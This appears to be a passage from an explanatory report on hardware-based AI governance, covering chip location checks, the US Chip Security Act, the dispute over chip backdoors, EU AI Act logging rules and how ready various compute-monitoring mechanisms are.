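A location check shows where a chip is, but not what the model running on it does or who is using it. The chip that processed the refused loan would have signed the same random number in the same way if the model had advised the bank to approve the loan. The user may also be in a different country from the chip, since companies can rent computing power abroad. The US Commerce Department has separate rules on such remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026.

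### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks or something similar in the United States. Members of both parties introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. On 3 December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include the Act in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

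The bill directs the Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad have a way to track their location or monitor the owner's inventory. Chip makers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached forbidden users. The bill allows three methods: inspections, sworn statements by companies and signals from the chips. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, concluded in September that signals were the cheapest of the three, according to Infobae. A company could comply through inspections or sworn statements, so the bill might produce little new hardware data.

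The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Industry groups had already asked Congress in 2025 for a full technical review before it passed any law. They also worry that foreign customers who distrust tracked chips will buy from competitors such as Huawei.

Supporters reply that the technology exists. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) summarises the interview. Foster added that the representatives never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm it.

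The better evidence for Foster's side is public. Researchers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100 chips, and NVIDIA now requires some customers to use a tool that reports location. It is therefore hard to call such checks infeasible when customers cooperate. Critics could more fairly call them untested, because a demonstration with a willing owner does not show how the checks would perform against smugglers who can tamper with the chips or disconnect them.

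The deadline is also in dispute. As introduced, the bill gave chip makers 180 days after it became law. Major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years, but the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that a systematic roll-out using features already in the chips could take as little as six months.

### The dispute over backdoors

China's cybersecurity regulator has asked NVIDIA whether location features could serve as backdoors that give the United States hidden access to Chinese systems. NVIDIA denied this and said its chips contain no backdoors or "kill switches", which would let someone shut them down remotely.

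Checking a chip's location doesn't require access to the data it is processing or the power to disable it. The chip only has to sign a number and return it to a landmark server, which receives no information about that data. The Chip Security Act would not give anyone the power to disable a chip found in the wrong country.

The regulator still has some reason to worry about what could come next. Foster plans to propose a stricter law requiring every advanced chip to verify a licence before going online. Ansari describes proposals for "region locking", which would disable a chip that could not prove its location. A government that depends on American chips may object to the first step because it expects stricter measures to follow.

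Customers also cannot fully check NVIDIA's denial. They can read the source code of the Fleet Intelligence agent, but parts of the driver are closed-source. A distrustful government would have little reason to accept the company's word until independent experts had examined the firmware and the chip's design.

### The European duty to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to addressing the loan customer's problem. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works once it is in use.

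Article 12 lists the log's minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for credit decisions, so it does not expressly require the bank to keep what an investigator would need to rerun the model.

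Companies generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The customer in the example complained after six months, so a company that kept only the minimum might already have deleted her entry. Banks instead follow the record-keeping rules in financial law, which may require them to keep logs longer. Article 86 also gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The log could help a company prepare that explanation but would not be enough by itself.

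The EU's logging rule was due to apply to credit scoring from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 delayed it to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as some machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives both dates.

Article 12 does not require the log to be kept in hardware, signed by a chip or protected by a hash chain. The bank could comply with an ordinary software log that it writes and stores itself. Regulators can demand the log, but Article 12 gives them no independent record to compare it with. No general AI law in the EU or the United States appears to require a hardware log either. The nearest equivalents are the rules for recorders in cars.

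The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Ansari reviewed the approaches of the EU, the United States and Britain, and found that all three relied on developers' figures for the size of training runs and had no independent technical means of checking them.

### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari collected the hardware-related mechanisms that researchers have proposed for governing AI, grouped them into 20 kinds and rated how close each one is to use. "Deployable" mechanisms exist as products or working prototypes. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "need research" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. Some mechanisms have two ratings because a simple version is ready before a secure one. The table gives the main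 examples.

| Readiness | Monitoring | Checking claims | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable | Cloud providers' records, coarse power monitoring, detecting training by cooperative customers | Physical inspection | Export controls, refusing service to cloud customers |
| Near-term | Location by signal delay, chip registers, identity checks on cloud customers | Attestation with commercial hardware | Limits on the size of clusters |
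| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip | Proof of training, FlexHEG, attestation that can resist a government | Off-switches, licences built into hardware |
| Speculative | None | Training runs that several parties must approve cryptographically | Limits on links between chips, built into the chips |

The deployable mechanisms mostly rely on a company that cooperates or a government with authority over it. Rivals negotiating a treaty cannot count on either. Ansari finds that such a treaty would most need the least mature mechanisms, including counters for operations on the chip, proof of training and enforcement built into hardware. Of the six ways to check claims, Ansari rates only physical inspection as deployable. It needs no new technology, but it takes a lot of work and does not allow continuous monitoring of a site.

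Counting a chip's operations is a simple idea, but it is far from ready. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, but its makers designed them for debugging, and people can access them through the firmware. One alternative would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each using up an allowance as the chip worked. At 40,000 transistors per block, they would take up 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5 per cent. Ansari doubts that blocks this small leave enough room for protection against attacks that read secrets from power draw or corrupt the circuit with sudden voltage changes.

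Some of the ratings already look dated. Ansari writes that nobody had systematically tested workload detectors against deliberate evasion, but the two 2026 studies described earlier did test them against disguised workloads. Ansari also writes that confidential computing does not yet work across several GPUs. The tests on eight B200s show that it now works within one server, but that is still far smaller than a training cluster with thousands of chips.

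Developing the on-chip mechanisms and deploying them widely would also take five and a half to eight years, according to an estimate Ansari cites, which is roughly in line with the earlier estimate for FlexHEG. Governments can impose such designs only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and China is investing heavily to end its dependence on those companies. If China succeeds before the new mechanisms are common, a treaty would need Chinese manufacturers to build them in as well.
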